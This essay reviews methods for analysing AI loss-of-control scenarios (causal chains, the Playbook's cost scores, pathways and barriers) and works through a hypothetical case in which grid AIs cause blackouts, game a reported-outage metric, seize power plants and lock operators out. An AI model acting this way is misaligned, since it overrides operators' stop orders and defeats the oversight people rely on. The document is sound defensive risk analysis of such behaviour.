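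Writing the chain down shows where people could intervene. In the biological attack example, developers could restrict the design tool at the start, and health authorities could limit the pandemic at the end. For sudden loss of control, Chin places nearly all the safeguards before the superintelligence exists. But gradual loss of control starts with useful AI that people want, so most of the safeguards have to come later, such as measures to ensure people can still meet their basic needs.

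But a three-box flowchart can leave out as many steps as a short phrase does. Somebody has to build a factory or let the AI use one before the superintelligence can have drones, and the AI has to find the last survivors before the drones can cause extinction. Chin also draws more detailed flowcharts, but he doesn't assign probabilities to the steps, and he says that each chart covers only one way the harm could happen.

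The method also works poorly for some harms. Chin names an unstable world as the hazard for war between countries racing to develop AI, and writes that the event "could be triggered by any event". Small incidents do start wars, but this description leaves the middle of the chain unspecified. An analyst would need a network of connected crises to describe the "hot mess" in Windows on Theory, because a single chain would leave most of them out.

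Chin pairs each chain with a historical precedent. For sudden loss of control, he chose the Chilean military's overthrow of President Salvador Allende in September 1973. Six months earlier, Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections, up from 36% in 1970, so growing public support didn't protect him. The coup shows how quickly an established government can lose control to a group that prepares in secret. But the army already had soldiers and tanks, so the coup doesn't help explain how a computer program would get the means to take over. The comparison is also limited because the dictatorship ended after 17 years.

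### Filtering and pricing published scenarios

Stix and colleagues took the scenarios in their Playbook from existing work. They searched 130 works for passages with enough causal detail, which could be either a story of the events that lead to an outcome or a detailed argument that an AI system could cause it. They kept the passages that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control, which left 40 scenarios. Of these, twelve had an outcome specific enough for them to estimate its economic cost, and half of the twelve came from two works.

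The last filter tested how clearly an author described the outcome, not how well they explained it. This favours extinction, because an analyst can estimate the cost of everyone dying without knowing how they die. Four of the twelve scenarios end in extinction. For one of these, Stix and colleagues quote Carlsmith's remark that "one salient route to disempowering humans would be extinction" as the outcome. Carlsmith argues at length about why AI might seek power, but that sentence doesn't explain how people would die. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may look more concrete than other outcomes because its cost is so easy to calculate.

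They used economic cost to stand in for both of the things they wanted to measure, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop), and converted it into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The table shows six of the scenarios. The scores follow from the formula.

| Scenario | How Stix and colleagues estimated the cost | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
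| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | One more American adult in 100 has an anxiety disorder | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems cause long blackouts | 5% to 15% of electricity demand goes unmet for three months | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| AI-controlled forces start a conflict between the US and China | The world economy shrinks by 1% to 10% | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| An AI helps terrorists to make biological weapons | The damage matches that of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
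| An AI releases a lethal virus | 25% to 35% of humanity dies | $120 trillion | 96 |
| An AI causes human extinction | Average of two estimates, one based on all the world's wealth and one on $50,000 per life | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The scale makes very different disasters look similar. Extinction scores only 16 points more than the blackouts, although its estimated cost is 240 times as high. That estimate also depends heavily on the price assigned to a life. American government agencies typically use more than $10 million, which would put the cost of 8 billion deaths at $80,000 trillion at least, nearly 150 times the figure in the table.

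A more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both measures. As a result, every scenario lies on the diagonal of their two-axis graph. They reasonably argue that longer disasters usually cost more, but an irreversible, low-cost disaster would receive a low score for persistence. Disempowerment could be such a disaster, and they left it out of the study because it is so hard to measure.

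The Playbook also divides the cause of a disaster into two parts. The first is a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control. The second is a "catalyst" that sets off the disaster, which can be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Stix and colleagues give the example of older language models that explained the word "distribute" when a user asked about a certain rare string of letters. A list that mentions only misalignment would miss disasters that start with a malfunction.

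They think a society that reached a state of vulnerability would almost certainly lose control eventually, because no AI system works perfectly forever. Whether that follows depends on how the risk changes over time. A fixed yearly chance of losing control would eventually add up to near certainty. But if the chance started at 1% a year and better safeguards halved it every ten years, the total would never go above about 18%. The argument therefore needs a reason why safeguards would stop improving, or why AI systems would become dangerous faster than safeguards improved.

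### Pathways and barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki want each step of a disaster explained separately, and they focus on the transitions between steps. For each transition, the analyst asks what could cause it and what could prevent it. The barriers they consider are alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery.

The method discourages analysts from trusting barriers too much. A barrier that blocks one necessary transition stops that pathway, but the AI might reach the same endpoint by another, and one weakness might disable several barriers at once.

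The work is a preprint from October 2026, so readers shouldn't assume that independent experts have checked it. It gives no probabilities, and although its title refers to failure modes, Sienicki and Sienicki say they don't carry out the standard engineering procedure, in which analysts score how often each failure occurs and how easily someone would detect it. They also define a "capability-control gap", the capability of AI systems minus society's ability to control them. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so nobody can calculate the gap. The method gives analysts a good set of questions, which they still have to answer themselves.

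### A blackout, step by step

The blackout scenario in the Playbook shows what those answers might look like. Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux published it in the newsletter of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. American electricity companies hand over much of the grid to increasingly powerful AI systems, which turn out to pursue the wrong target. The systems balance the grid by cutting off people's power. Frightened customers buy batteries, and charging the batteries raises demand, so the blackouts get longer. The systems take control of power plants and hold back battery production. By 2028, some systems block human intervention entirely. Countries eventually remove AI from their essential services, but the services get worse and people grow angry.

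The table breaks the story into steps and adds a final step that isn't in the story. The evidence and barriers go beyond what the Playbook provides.

| Step | Evidence that would support it | Barrier that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies let AI systems disconnect customers and control power plants | Software settings that allow this without an operator's approval | A rule that the AI recommends and an operator decides |
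| The systems pursue the wrong target | Simulations in which a system improves its score by cutting people off | A score that treats every hour without power as a cost |
| The systems cause repeated blackouts | Trials in which a system disconnects more people as it learns | A fixed limit on how many customers it can disconnect |
| Batteries raise demand and make the blackouts worse | Sales and charging records from earlier blackouts | Chargers that take turns when the power returns |
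| The systems hold back battery production | Records showing that a system singles out battery factories | Rules that set the order in which customers lose power |
| The systems lock operators out | Drills in which a system ignores or reverses an order to stop | Switches that staff can work by hand |
| Blackouts continue for months in America and Europe | Many companies that use the same system and couldn't run the grid without it | Different systems in neighbouring regions, and crews trained to restart the grid |
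| Society never recovers | Damage that remains after the AI has gone and that people can't repair | Spare equipment, stored food and help from other countries |

The Playbook's advice applies most directly to the first step. Stix and colleagues recommend looking at where and why a company uses an AI system, which resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, a system that forecasts electricity demand doesn't need permission to disconnect customers. They expect limits on what AI systems can reach and do to weaken over time, because a company may save money by letting its AI act freely. To judge how likely the first step is, an analyst could track how many electricity companies have already stopped requiring human approval.

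An AI that runs a power grid, for example, could be given the wrong target. Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. Suppose demand exceeds supply by 5 megawatts for an hour. A reserve power plant could fill the gap at $200 per megawatt-hour, or $1,000 in total, while disconnecting a few thousand homes would cost the company almost nothing. An AI that only had to balance the grid cheaply would disconnect the homes. If its score also subtracted $10,000 for each megawatt-hour that customers didn't receive, disconnecting them would lower the score by $50,000, so the AI would start the plant.

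Some grid operators already include a penalty like this in their software, so this mistake may be unlikely. But a subtler one could go unnoticed. For example, if the score counted only the blackouts that customers report, an AI could improve it by making blackouts harder to report.

Batteries can make things worse mainly because people charge them at the same time. A town of 100,000 homes that use 1 kilowatt each needs 100 megawatts. If 20,000 of those homes have batteries that charge at 5 kilowatts when the power comes back, they add another 100 megawatts and double the demand. The AI detects a new shortage and cuts the town off again. This step is plausible but easy to prevent, because chargers that spread the same charging over four times as long would add only 25 megawatts.

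An AI wouldn't need access to the battery factories' computers to hold back production, because it could cut off their electricity. Preventing operators from restoring the power is harder. In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and restored the power by hand within hours. A misaligned AI would have more time to prepare than those attackers did, but staff could still restore the power this way as long as the hand-operated switches worked and enough people knew how to use them.

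The scale of the story also needs explaining. To estimate the cost, Stix and colleagues assumed that between 5% and 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. At the low end, that is 82 million megawatt-hours, which they valued at $10,000 each:

82,000,000 × $10,000 = $0.82 trillion

The high estimate is 246 million megawatt-hours at $15,000 each, or $3.69 trillion, and the average of the low and high estimates is $2.26 trillion. (The Playbook misprints the low estimate as $0.82 billion.) The total is very uncertain because the prices come from outages of 8 to 16 hours, while this one lasts three months. People would adapt to some of the disruption in that time, but hospitals might run out of fuel for their generators.

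The middle of this range is equivalent to cutting off 79 million people for the whole three months. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a $100 billion attack would have to cut off about 100 million people for roughly a week. Such an attack would cause about a tenth of the disruption in the Playbook's estimate, but would still be about 10,000 times worse than any cyberattack on a grid so far.

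GovAI finds that the main obstacle for attackers is coordination, because they would have to strike dozens or hundreds of targets. Coordination would be easier for a misaligned AI that already ran the grid. If one company supplied the same AI system to most of the electricity industry, the system would be inside the targets from the start, and the same fault could appear everywhere at once. This scenario is therefore much more plausible in an industry with one supplier than in one with twenty.

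Large blackouts have happened by accident. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, so operators didn't realise that power lines were failing, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Most had it back within two days. The accident supports the claim that a local fault can spread across a continent's grid, but it also shows how quickly people can recover when most of the equipment is undamaged and trained staff can restart it.

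The story does not lead to any of the three endpoints. The countries remove the AI, and Stix and colleagues classify the scenario as a loss of control that people can contain at great cost. To turn the scenario into an irreversible collapse, an author would have to add lasting damage. The AI might, for instance, ruin large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. But a country could rebuild even after two years without reliable electricity, unless something else prevented it from making or importing the parts.

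The barriers in the table may not be independent. Suppose an operator's approval, the hand-operated switches and the restart crews each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But the same people may do all three jobs. If the company dismisses those people because the AI has worked perfectly for five years, all three barriers fail together, so the chance of that happening could be as high as 10%. An inspector could check for this by counting how many of the company's safeguards depend on the same few employees.
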